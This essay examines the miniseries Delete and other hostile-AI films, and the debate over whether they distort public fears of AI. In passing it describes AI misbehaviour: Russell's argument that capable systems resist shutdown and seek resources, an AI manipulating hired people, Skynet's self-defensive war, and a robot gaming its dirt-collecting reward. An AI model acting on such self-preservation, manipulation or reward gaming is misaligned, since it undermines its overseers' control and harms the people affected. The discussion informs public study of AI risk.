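# Films about sentient, hostile machines and their effect on public fears of AI

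## The story told in Delete and where it comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work that people do with their minds, such as holding a conversation, planning a route, writing a program or recognising a face. Writers imagined such machines well before engineers could build any, and in many of their stories the machine turns on the people who made it. Film took up the theme in the 1920s. One version is now so familiar that many people could recount it without thinking of a particular film. In this version, a machine becomes conscious, decides that humans are its enemy, and seizes the weapons and the power grid. The heroes have to stop it before it kills everyone.

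People who work on AI and its regulation disagree about how this story affects the public. Some complain that it frightens people about an imaginary danger and draws attention away from real ones. Others think it has given people a rough but useful warning. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic claimed that fiction about evil machines had also affected the behaviour of its own AI models, which learn from huge amounts of text.

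The television miniseries *Delete* (2013) tells the familiar story of a sentient, hostile machine and adds very little to it. It is a useful example partly because it is a minor work. Its writers used the standard elements in the standard order, which makes the story's assumptions easy to see.

### The miniseries

Joseph Mallozzi and Paul Mullie, who had written for the *Stargate* television series, wrote the script for *Delete*. Steve Barron, the director of *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles* (1990), directed it. When GateWorld (2012), a *Stargate* news site, reported on the production, filming had already begun in Vancouver but no network had agreed to show it. *Delete* came out in August 2013, according to Moria Reviews, a site that reviews fantastic cinema. The American channel Reelz broadcast it, and Tyler Foster (2013), in a disc review for DVD Talk, places it in the channel's "Doomsday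 Series" of two-part disaster stories. It has two parts of about 90 minutes each, though one Apple TV page lists two episodes, another lists three, and a third offers it as a single film of just under three hours.

The story opens with a computer failure that nearly causes a catastrophe at an Iranian nuclear plant. Jesse, a reporter, investigates against her editors' orders. She goes to Daniel, a teenage hacker, and through him reaches Dubito, an outlaw hacker group that everyone believes is behind the attack. The member who meets them gives a one-word warning, "Armageddon", before an assassin kills him, and government agents then kill the rest of the group. Meanwhile, a missile strikes San Francisco. Moria writes that something has redirected the launch onto a neighbourhood of the city, while in the distributor's synopsis, Sphere Abacus' *Delete*, a computer worm causes a missile interceptor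 to explode overhead.

The FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) suspect Jesse and Daniel, who keep investigating on their own. Daniel works out that an artificial intelligence has come to life on the internet. Dubito already knew this, and its members had been trying to reverse the web's growing self-awareness. According to GateWorld, Seth Green, who plays the hacker called Lucifer, described his character as someone who "saw the AI coming and tried to stop it early on".

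Much of the suspense then comes from the AI's efforts to keep Jesse and Daniel away from a disk drive that it does not want anyone to read. It tracks them, feeds them false data, issues warrants for their arrest and imitates other people's voices on the telephone. Meanwhile, transport and banking collapse, the president declares martial law, and garbled communications push the United States towards war with other nuclear powers. Foster mentions a runaway train with tankers of poison gas and a threat to stop the pacemaker of a general's daughter. He also describes a scene where Daniel puts on a headset and enters the network, and the AI takes on Jesse's appearance to tempt him into joining with it.

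Two plans for stopping the AI compete at the end. The military wants to set off nuclear warheads to produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that burns out electronic equipment. This would kill the AI but also destroy nearly all other electronics. The heroes want to make a second AI to attack the first. The drawback is that the second AI could also be a threat, and the press release that GateWorld quoted in 2012 called it "equally alive, intelligent and dangerous".

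Foster thought *Delete* the silliest of the Doomsday Series and told his readers to skip it, and Moria's reviewer found it a bore. The Moria reviewer also noted that the film, in which a malevolent machine turns surveillance against the public, happened to appear two months after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of the NSA's surveillance, yet it casts the agency as more or less the good side. *Delete* did better at British Columbia's film and television awards, where it won the television-movie prizes for direction, screenwriting and picture editing (Leo Awards, 2014). However, the screenplay had only one rival, and the prize for best television movie went to a film about the hockey player Gordie Howe.

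### The Singularity, and how much of it the script uses

The characters in *Delete* call what has happened the Singularity, and some of them say they expected it, but not so soon. Moria's main complaint about the script, apart from the dullness, is that Mallozzi and Mullie borrowed this word and got the idea wrong.

The idea owes most of its currency to two people, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. His argument builds on one that the mathematician I. J. Good had made in the 1960s, and it has three steps:

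- People build a machine that is better than any human being at every intellectual task.
- Designing machines is an intellectual task, so this machine can design a better machine than people can.
- The better machine can do the same again, and sooner, so that each round takes less time than the one before and human understanding falls behind.

The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves or their successors faster than people can follow. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge chose the word "Singularity" because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would stop working at that point.

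Moria's reviewer objects that *Delete* shows no intellectual runaway and that the AI simply appears. In the reviewers' accounts of the plot, no machine designs a better one, and the human characters have to supply a second AI when the story needs it. The reviewer is right, and the omission is large because Vinge described the runaway as the essence of the Singularity.

The reviewer also says that Vinge's Singularity does not arise from nothing, but the script is easier to defend on this point than he allows. Vinge listed several routes to superhuman intelligence, one of which was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". Vinge expected the decisive event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved, and he wrote that if computers were embedded in enough objects, it might seem as though all our artefacts had suddenly woken. Mallozzi and Mullie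 could have taken their premise almost unchanged from that page of his essay.

The network in Vinge's list includes the people who use it. He was thinking of the internet as a combined human and machine tool, and his example was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, whose "group mind" helped administrators keep their computers running. If *Delete* drew on this idea, it left out the users, because in the film the web wakes up without them and is hostile to them.

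### Six claims about dangerous AI

The plot of *Delete* rests on six claims about what a dangerous AI would be like.

1. **It arises unplanned from the network.** No laboratory builds the AI and no government orders it. Foster writes that it "manifested itself" out of the world's computers.
2. **It appears suddenly.** There is no series of weaker systems from which anyone could have learned. Apart from the hackers, the world finds out when things start to explode.
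3. **It is conscious.** Sphere Abacus calls the web "a conscious entity", and the other synopses say much the same.
4. **It wants to destroy humanity.** Killing everyone is the AI's purpose and not a side effect of something else it is doing. Foster gives the reasoning behind the premise: the machine judges human beings too violent and destructive to go on living.
5. **It can control whatever is connected.** Missiles, trains, banks, cameras, telephones, police databases and a pacemaker all obey it, and nobody has to give it access.
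6. **Another AI can beat it.** Human beings cannot switch the AI off without wrecking their own civilisation, but a second machine of equal power will fight it on their behalf.

Most of these claims do not depend on one another. A company could build an AI on purpose and still find that it became dangerous overnight. A conscious machine might be friendly, and one with no experiences might do great harm if its goal required it. Whether each of the six claims holds for real systems is a technical question, and the answer may differ from claim to claim. The film combines all six in a single character, so viewers have no occasion to consider them separately.

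**Sentience**, used here interchangeably with **consciousness**, means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the system. A dog with a burnt paw is sentient, but almost everyone agrees that a thermostat is not.

An **agent** is a system that chooses actions to bring about some result, and it may or may not be conscious. A chess program is an agent because it picks moves that lead to a win, even if it has to give up a queen, but hardly anyone supposes that it enjoys winning. The script of *Delete* treats becoming sentient and becoming an agent as a single event, in which the web wakes up and from then on has a purpose. Vinge made a similar connection when he wrote of computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, as though the two would naturally come together, though he put "awake" in quotation marks.

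**Misalignment** is when a system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. The system need not be hostile. Suppose that engineers who want a clean floor reward a robot for every gram of dirt it picks up, and the robot learns to empty its bin onto the carpet and start again. *Delete* fits this definition badly because nobody intended the web to pursue anything. By letting the AI make itself, Mallozzi and Mullie left out the stage at which real developers decide what to train a system for and how to check that the training worked.

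*Delete* spends most of its running time on **loss of control**, a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. The threat in the story is an **existential risk**, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### Earlier and later versions of the story

None of the six claims was new in 2013. The table shows which of them appear in six other works, three of which are film series or sequels. Some entries are matters of judgement, especially in the consciousness column, because a character who says "I" may or may not be having experiences.

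| Work | Unplanned, from the network | Sudden | Conscious | Wants to destroy humanity | Controls whatever is connected | Another AI beats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1921) | no | no | in part | yes | no | no |
| "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1960s) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | no | yes | unclear | no | in part | no, they unite |
| The *Terminator* films (from 1984) | in part | yes | yes | yes | yes | in part |
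| *Delete* (2013) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) | no | yes | yes | yes | in part | yes |
| *Mission: Impossible* (2023 and 2025) | in part | unclear | yes | yes | yes | no |

*R.U.R.*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, introduced the word "robot". A factory manufactures artificial workers and sells them for years. A scientist there alters some of them to make them more like people, and the robots then organise and kill every human being but one. These events are planned and involve no digital technology, and the human characters ignore the long build-up to the catastrophe. The theme was older than the play. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey of early computer stories, mentions that critics have compared *R.U.R.* with *Frankenstein* and with the medieval Jewish legend of the golem, an artificial man. It also describes Edmond Hamilton's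 "The Metal Giants" (1926), in which a scientist builds a metal brain and then, as a separate step, gives it consciousness with a special kind of wave. While he is away, the brain starts building giants three hundred feet high to conquer the world.

The closest ancestor of *Delete*, in which a mind forms on the internet, is Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein", written half a century earlier. In Clarke's story, the world's telephone exchanges become so densely linked that the network comes to life. Moria's reviewer thinks the premise of *Delete* is as absurd as expecting a mind to form where everybody's telephone conversations take place, which is the premise of Clarke's story. The History of Information entry *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* quotes a summary by the journalist John Markoff, in which the network behaves like a newborn baby and causes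 global chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems. The entry also quotes a report that Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, credits the story as an inspiration.

Unlike *Delete*'s network, Clarke's does not hate anyone or wish to destroy mankind. It is like a baby that grabs at whatever it can reach, and it can do terrible damage if it can reach the military. A story about a sentient network therefore does not need the AI to be malicious.

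In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the United States deliberately builds a computer to control its nuclear missiles. Colossus soon discovers that the Soviet Union has built one too. The two machines demand a connection, merge, and announce that they will now govern the world, using the missiles to enforce their rule. They want to rule people and end war, but not to exterminate anyone who obeys. Moria's reviewer cites this film in criticizing the ending of *Delete*, where the heroes release an untested AI, hoping it will fight the first one. In *Colossus* the second machine sided with the first, and the heroes of *Delete* have no particular reason to expect anything else.

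Skynet, the enemy in the *Terminator* films, is another American defence system. According to *Terminator 2* (1991), it becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war in self-defence, a motive that *Delete*'s AI lacks. In *Terminator 3* (2003), Skynet is software that has spread across the internet, so the heroes find no central computer to blow up. In the later films, a captured and reprogrammed Terminator fights on the human side, though it protects particular people and does not take on Skynet alone.

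*Avengers: Age of Ultron*, released two years after *Delete*, comes closest to the same ending. Two scientists trying to create a peacekeeping program produce Ultron, who wakes, studies humanity and concludes that it must be wiped out. He escapes through the internet, but another artificial being, the Vision, drives him out of it and later destroys him. The Entity, the enemy in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), begins as a cyberweapon and develops beyond what its makers intended. Like the AI in *Delete*, it falsifies data and imitates the voices of people the heroes trust, and in the second film it targets the world's nuclear arsenals. The heroes defeat it with hostile code and a trap, without help from a rival AI.

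The table shows that these stories often feature a machine that suddenly becomes conscious and murderous, but its origin is rarely unplanned. In every film version except *Delete*, somebody sets out to build something, and in three of them (*Colossus*, *Terminator* and *Mission: Impossible*) it is a weapon or a defence system. Those three films are partly about the folly of handing such a system to a machine, and a viewer can come away blaming a general or a contractor. *Delete* also has foolish generals, but their folly lies in how they respond to the AI. Nobody is to blame for its existence, and there is nothing anyone should have done differently, except perhaps connect fewer things to the internet.

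### How typical the story is

A few famous films cannot show what films about AI are usually like, and people who have tried to count such films have found more variety than the famous ones suggest.

Andrew Maynard, in *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think* (2026), assembled 169 films from 1927 to 2026 in which AI is central to the plot. They come from 31 countries and are in 21 languages. He sorted them by the kind of future that each one shows:

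- 32% (about 54 films) show a dystopia, a future substantially worse than the present, in which AI is a cause or an instrument of the worsening.
- 22% show a continuation, which is the present with AI added and society otherwise unchanged.
- 12% show gradual improvement, for which he uses the word "protopia".

The remaining third falls into five smaller categories, including utopias and films that leave the future open. The dystopian share declined over the period. Of the five countries or regions Maynard compared, the United States had the least dystopian output, which surprised him.

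He built the corpus with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant that he calls a "not-always-reliable research assistant". He directed and checked its work at each step, but he does not claim the study is of publication quality, and he says another person might classify the films differently.

The 32% covers only the films Maynard classes as dystopias. Films in which AI defeats, displaces or wipes out humanity fall into one of his smaller categories, "supersession", so the figure leaves out some of the bleakest stories in the corpus. It may also leave out hostile-AI films that finish with the AI dead and ordinary life resuming, as many do, because these could count as continuations. Maynard separately labels whether a film presents its AI mainly as a risk, as a benefit, as neutral or as something more complicated, and he points out that some continuation films do contain a risky AI. The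 32% therefore measures how many films show dystopian futures, not how many have a villain like the one in *Delete*.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works for *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and sorted what they found into four pairs of hopes and fears. People hope that AI will give them much longer lives but fear losing their identity in the process, and they hope for freedom from work but fear becoming redundant. They also hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that humans will then no longer need each other, and they hope for power over others but fear that the machines will rise up. *Delete* deals only with the last of these fears, so its scope seems rather narrow. Nobody in it loses a job to a machine or prefers a machine's company to a friend's,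 except possibly Daniel during his few minutes in the headset.

Bieńko, Cegliński and colleagues, supervised students at SWPS University in Warsaw, analysed 51 films and 22 series for *Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (2023). They did not try for a representative sample. They took most of their titles from box-office tables and a Polish film site's most popular and best-rated lists, included only Western productions, and recorded the themes they saw. The most common theme was humanisation, in which the film gives the machine a human body or human emotions. Across all decades, they counted humanisation 113 times and the theme of utopia and dystopia 15 times. These figures do not measure hostility, since a humanised machine can be a murderer, but they do suggest that the claim about consciousness is the most ordinary part of *Delete*. The film's villain consists only of network traffic, yet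 the filmmakers gave it an actress's face for a couple of scenes.

The choice of films matters because dystopias' share of films can differ greatly from their share of viewers. Suppose three of ten films are dystopian. If each of the three sells 50 million tickets and each of the other seven sells one million, dystopias make up 30% of the films but about 96% of the tickets. If the sales are reversed, they make up less than 1% of the tickets. Maynard acknowledges that a Hollywood blockbuster probably has far more influence than a small independent film, but he leaves the weighting for later work, so his corpus gives a little-seen art film the same weight as *The Terminator*. The Polish selection comes closer to what audiences watched, although it also doesn't weight titles by audience and includes a few works that appeared in none of the rankings.

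Even if someone collected ticket sales for all 169 films, they would not show which stories people draw on when they think about AI. People also watch old films on television and online, some of them many times, and many people know what Skynet is without having seen a *Terminator* film. The Polish project has a first indication that people do draw on such stories. In May 2023 the polling company Ipsos interviewed a representative sample of 1,008 people in Poland for the project, and 30% said they got information about AI from science-fiction films and series. More people named the news media (56%) and conversations with friends (35%), and fewer named popular science books (12%).

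## The view that such films mislead the public

The Ipsos survey found that 30% of people in Poland get information about AI from science-fiction films and series, so it matters whether that information is any good. Many writers on AI think it is bad, though they disagree about why. Some think that AI poses no great danger and that people fear it because of films. Others think AI might destroy humanity, but not for any reason that appears in *Delete*. Still others are mainly concerned with the harm AI is doing now, and complain that stories about killer machines distract from it.

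Critics of such films disagree widely about *Ex Machina*, which reached American cinemas in 2015. In the film, a robot with a woman's face and body charms a young programmer into helping her escape and then leaves him locked in. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, put it on a mock shortlist for a "Best Techno-pocalypse" Oscar in its essay *Policymakers, Don’t Take Your Clues from “Techno-pocalypse” Movies*, published just before the 2016 Academy Awards. Eden, in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), counted the robot among the subtler and more rational AIs in fiction. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had a different objection. Its 2018 press release, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter*, cites the film as an example of how cinema sexualises AI.

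### A small danger and a borrowed fear

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) argued that science fiction exists to entertain and that politicians should not take guidance from it. People have told stories about evil machines for more than two hundred years, and when prominent scientists began to warn that humans could lose control of AI, ITIF regarded their warnings as more of the same "paranoia". It saw no evidence that real AI was nearly as sophisticated as the machines in films. It also thought that legislators with doomsday films in mind could pass laws that slow innovation and make it harder to win support for AI research.

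ITIF's evidence that films cause any of this is weak. It described a 2013 Senate hearing on threats from space at which a senator brought up *Armageddon*, a film about astronauts who try to blow up an asteroid. A professor from the Naval War College explained at the hearing that the film was a poor guide to what the United States should do, and ITIF did not claim that any policy resulted from the exchange. ITIF also cited a 2015 survey in which 22% of American adults said they were afraid of AI, more than said they feared death. Their fear may have come from films, but it may also have come from the scientists' warnings, which were in the news at the time.

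Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, has a more technical argument for the same conclusion. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) argued that animals evolved a survival instinct, which leads to the impulse to dominate others, whereas AI never had to evolve and so has neither. In a Financial Times interview summarised by CoinGeek, he attributed the supposed threat to science fiction and to watching *The Terminator* too often. He expected AI to surpass people in most domains and remain under their control, because in his view intelligence has nothing to do with wanting to dominate, even among humans.

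By May 2026, Yann LeCun was putting more weight on the harm caused by fear of AI. In an interview for Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called talk of extinction "extremely destructive" as well as wrong. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that a small proportion of high-school students were "actually kind of depressed" because they had read that AI would cause human extinction. François Chollet, another AI researcher, made a similar complaint while at Google. According to The Decoder, he sometimes heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they expected AI to kill them within ten or twenty years, and he did not think a "Skynet takeover" was worth worrying about. These accounts are believable, but they are anecdotes, since neither man offered a count.

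LeCun's students had read about extinction rather than seen it in films. His complaint in 2026 was about exaggerated claims for the technology, and Axios contrasted it with warnings from chief executives. In 2016 ITIF could treat such warnings as repeating ideas from films. A sceptic who makes the same argument ten years later has to explain why people who build AI systems would base their expectations on *The Terminator*.

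LeCun also doubts that present systems will ever match people. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn mostly from text, and according to Brown University (2026) he considers them essentially a dead end. He wants systems with a "world model", which could plan by predicting the results of their actions. He has a professional stake in the question, since the biographical note in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026) lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. Even if he is right about language models, a system could do a good deal of damage before reaching human-level intelligence. The planning systems he recommends are also closer than chatbots to the machines that worry the next group of critics.

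### A real danger with the wrong cause

In November 2014 the online magazine Edge published a talk in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier attacked what he called the mythology of AI. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, agreed with part of the complaint in his reply, *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014). In a passage that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute quoted on its website, he wrote that the main concern was the ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". He meant decisions that achieve the goal a human designer has written down well.

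Suppose a company tells a system to run a factory and maximise its output. The system can adjust the speed of the machines, the working hours, the electricity it buys and the amount of waste it lets into the river, but the goal includes none of these. If dumping more waste allows even slightly more output, the system will dump as much as it can, without any hostility towards the fish. Russell made the general point that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, they may hate the result. He compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which someone gets exactly what he asked for.

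Russell added that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, because finishing its task requires both (a later section examines this claim). Here he and LeCun do disagree. LeCun's argument rules out a machine with an inborn wish to survive, which Russell can accept because the machine he describes protects itself only to finish its task.

The campaign group behind the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* went through the film version point by point. Newspapers that illustrate stories about AI with an armed, evil-looking robot manage, it said, to summarise exactly the scenario that AI researchers do not worry about, and it counted three mistakes in the picture:

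- **Consciousness.** A driverless car that hits a pedestrian does the same damage whether or not it feels like anything to be the car.
- **Evil.** The worry is competence. People who build a hydroelectric dam do not hate the ants whose hill will end up under water.
- **Robots.** A superhuman AI with the wrong goals would need no body, only an internet connection, through which it could make money and pay or manipulate people to act for it.

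*Delete* makes the first two mistakes in the third and fourth of its six claims. It avoids the third mistake because its villain has no body. Its fifth claim, that the AI can control anything connected, is close to these critics' own view, since Russell warned about a capable decision maker with access to billions of screens and most of our infrastructure.

In *The Singularity Controversy*, written for policymakers, Amnon Eden separated serious hypotheses about a Singularity from what he called "pulp" singularities, in which an army of hostile machines hunts people down. Eden ran a think tank called the Sapience Project and had edited a volume of essays by researchers on both sides of the argument. He reported that nearly all the serious writers reject the robot uprising and think the danger is that machines would be indifferent to people. His example was the sea mink, a North American animal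 that hunters wiped out for its fur without intending to make it extinct.

Eden argues that the films do harm mainly by making AI risk look silly. Journalists put Arnold Schwarzenegger's face on articles about the subject. Critics then attack the films' plots, and some have attributed those plots to researchers who had explicitly rejected them. A February 2025 article from UniSC, an Australian university, addressed the same reaction. Its list of comforting myths began with the idea that human-level AI is "just science fiction". ITIF worried that films make people too afraid. If Eden is right, they can also make people less afraid than they should be, because people don't want to be seen as believing in Skynet. A viewer who has learned to fear sentient machines may also worry less about a particular machine on hearing that it isn't sentient.

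This account is plausible, but Eden's own explanation of the error makes it less clear how much films are to blame. He wrote that people have an "anthropomorphic bias", a habit of expecting any agent to develop human emotions and needs. If people have that habit anyway, screenwriters may be exploiting a mistake that audiences would make without them. The legend of the golem, which is much older than cinema, suggests that they would.

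### Attention taken from present harms

In 2017 and 2018 the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge brought together more than 150 experts for four workshops on stories about AI. The Royal Society published the results as *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who later sorted hopes and fears about AI into four pairs, were among its seven authors. The accompanying release included the question of why Western stories are full of hyper-aggressive figures such as the Terminator, while Japanese ones more often feature a friend or a tool, such as the robot cat Doraemon.

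The Royal Society (2017) pointed out that stories give AI a human shape, whereas real systems are often distributed and sit inside larger ones, for example to help doctors detect breast cancer or to speed up the emergency services' response to floods. Systems that do harm also differ from the AI in stories. Someone who had learned about AI from *Delete* might not recognise a program that wrongly rejects job applications as AI, because it has no human form and no plan of its own.

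The report's proposed remedy was more stories. Gaskell (2019) quotes its recommendations, which included learning from stories about other disruptive technologies, involving a wider range of authors and protagonists, and creating places for public discussion. According to the release, the purpose was to secure public confidence in what the technology could do. In that respect, the Royal Society was closer to ITIF than to the activists who want the public to be angrier about AI.

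The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru are probably the best known of those activists. They argue that talk of runaway machines takes attention away from the harm that companies are already doing with AI. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, made a similar complaint in 2023, when the heads of AI companies were warning of extinction. She told ABC News that much of this talk was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis" (AI Now Institute, *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence*, 2023). Like LeCun in 2026, she was talking about statements from people in the industry, not about films.

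Lanier gave the most careful argument for the charge of distraction in the talk that Russell answered, Edge's *The Myth Of AI*. He asked his audience to imagine that somebody works out how to print small, cheap assassination drones, and that either teenagers or terrorists or a self-directed AI program sends them out to kill people at random. Lanier thought it made no difference which. He located the problem in what he called the actuator, the part of the system that acts on the physical world, and argued that society has to stop such drones from spreading in either case. He thought people in the technology business preferred to talk about AI taking over because the political problem was so uncomfortable.

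The argument fits *Delete* well, since nobody in the film would die if the AI couldn't reach the missiles, trains and power stations. A government that protected them against human hackers would also do much to protect them against a machine. The argument is weaker against a system that can find new actuators. The Future of Life Institute's AI hires people who don't know whom they are working for, so locking up one kind of drone cannot stop it. Lanier answered in 2014 that no such program existed and that the worry was speculative, which was reasonable then but would not hold indefinitely.

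Whether fear of a takeover actually crowds out concern about other harms is something surveys can check, and a later section does so.

### How a film could change what people expect

All these critics assume that films affect how people later think about real machines. Psychologists and other researchers have proposed several ways this could happen.

The **availability heuristic** is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1973. In one of their experiments, they asked people whether the letter K appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. Most people chose first, because words that begin with K are easier to think of, although K was more common in third place. By the same process, a viewer of *Delete* who is asked whether AI could get out of control would quickly remember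 the missile falling on San Francisco. Because the scene is easy to remember, such an event would seem likely, even if the viewer never believed the missile was real.

**Cultivation theory** concerns the effect of years of viewing rather than of any one programme. George Gerbner, who developed it from the late 1960s, noticed that violent crime was far more common on American television than in American life. When he asked people about their chances of meeting violence, heavy viewers tended to give answers closer to what television showed. Critics replied that people in dangerous neighbourhoods might stay in, watch more television and also have good reason to be afraid. On this theory, *Delete* would matter only as a very small part of everything a viewer watches.

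**Narrative transportation** is absorption in a story to the point where the reader or viewer stops arguing with it. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock tested the idea in 2000 with a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more they agreed with beliefs the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. It made little difference whether the researchers presented the story as fact or fiction. If absorption causes this agreement, a gripping film should influence viewers more than a dull one, and *Delete*, judging by its reviews, should have had almost no influence.

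The political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave used the term **synthetic experiences** for impressions and half-memories that people acquire from fiction and then use much as they use real experiences. Few people have sat in a war room or watched a coup, so what they know about these things comes from novels and films. For most of the history of film, people learned about AI in the same way. Many people now use AI systems themselves, but writing a letter with a chatbot gives them no experience of a machine that is out of control.

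These accounts lead to different predictions, and a later section covers the experimental findings. None of them implies that films mislead, because the same processes would also make a sound warning about a real danger easy to remember. The critics also need to show that what people remember is wrong, which depends on facts about AI rather than psychology.

### Generalizing from fictional evidence

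Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent most of his career arguing that superhuman AI could kill everyone, found that more than half the time people responded to the subject by mentioning the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) explained why it is a mistake to treat events in a story as if they were observations of how the world works. He first named this mistake "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*.

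Yudkowsky began by arguing that a forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and another 20%, but a novelist has to choose one. He parodied the alternative with a hero who creeps into an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. Once a writer has chosen hundreds of details, they get a short label, such as "Skynet", and together start to feel like a single possibility.

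The label then shapes what people ask. Someone who begins with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped the hardest part, working out which possibilities deserve attention. Yudkowsky measured this in bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds on a claim. For illustration, he gave the *Matrix* scenario starting odds of about 1 to 2<sup>100</sup>. Ninety-eight bits of evidence would raise them to 1 to 4, and ten more would make the scenario a near certainty, at 256 to 1 in favour. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the scenario worth considering, and someone who starts from the film has gathered none of it.

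Yudkowsky thought that audiences don't believe *The Terminator* but still treat it as a case from history, as if it had happened on some other planet. As he put it, "The movie is not believed, but it is cognitively available." Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. But when someone mentions building a very clever AI, people ask whether that led to nuclear war in the film.

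Yudkowsky also caught himself treating fiction as evidence. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people more intelligent, someone cited a Vernor Vinge character who had such a connection but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. He allowed that Vinge's choice might reflect Vinge's own forecast, in which case it deserved as much weight as that forecast. So it is fine to take an idea from a story and then look for reasons to accept or reject it.

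His logic is sound, but his claims about audiences rest mostly on his own conversations. He also cited research in which glimpsing a single word changed people's judgements, but psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known results of that kind. The same logic applies to cheerful stories. ITIF recommended *Star Wars* for showing AI as a useful tool with no will of its own. That description is questionable, since the series begins with a robot running away from its new owner. Even if it were accurate, it would not be evidence about real AI.

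### Good-story bias

Yudkowsky borrowed one of his points from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) described a "good-story bias": if television, films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people will overestimate the chance of events that make a good story. He asked when readers had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. He thought this may be much more probable than an invasion that human heroes repel, but would not make an entertaining film.

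*Delete* has the features Bostrom would expect in a disaster story that sells. The AI gives its opponents several days, makes mistakes, takes an interest in two attractive young people and loses in the second episode. If it had killed everyone in a single afternoon because of a badly written goal, there would have been no story left for that episode.

Correcting for good-story bias means giving less credence to exciting scenarios and more to boring ones, which does not necessarily lower the total risk. For example, someone might put the chance of a dramatic AI war at 5% and the chance of an undramatic AI catastrophe at 1%, for a total of 6% if the two cannot both happen. If she then lowered the first figure to 2% and raised the second to 6%, her total would rise to 8%. With other figures it would fall. Bostrom said only that the correction might increase the probability of existential risks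 as a group. He estimated the total risk at 25% or more, so he was not using the bias to reassure people. He also described the evidence on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous, and he introduced his argument with "suppose".

### The odds of the whole plot

The six claims in *Delete* make it possible to put numbers on Yudkowsky's point about bundled details. Suppose that each claim is as likely to be true as false, and that the truth of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all six are true is then one half multiplied by itself six times:

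(1/2)<sup>6</sup> = 1/64, or about 1.6%.

A viewer could find each claim plausible and still be almost sure that the whole story would not happen. The probability of one half is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. If each of the six claims had a 90% chance, the whole plot would have a 53% chance. The claims are also not fully independent, because an AI that nobody planned is more likely to take people by surprise. If the second claim always followed from the first, there would be only five halves to multiply, giving a chance of 1 in 32.

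The same arithmetic does not support a viewer's conclusion that AI is safe because the plot is absurd. The table shows the chances of some other outcomes under the same assumptions.

| Outcome | Claims involved | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Everything happens as in *Delete* | all six true | 1/64 (1.6%) |
| *Delete* is wrong on every point | all six false | 1/64 (1.6%) |
| An AI wants to destroy humanity and controls whatever is connected | 4 and 5 true, the rest either way | 1/4 (25%) |
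| The same, and no other AI can beat it | 4 and 5 true, 6 false | 1/8 (12.5%) |

A murderous AI in control of everything connected is sixteen times as likely as the plot of *Delete*, because the AI need not be conscious, come from the same source or arrive as quickly as the one in the film. In half of those cases no second machine can save anyone, so the outcome is worse than in the film. The table also leaves out every route to harm that involves no wish to destroy humanity, including the badly specified goals that Russell describes and the teenagers with drones that Lanier describes.

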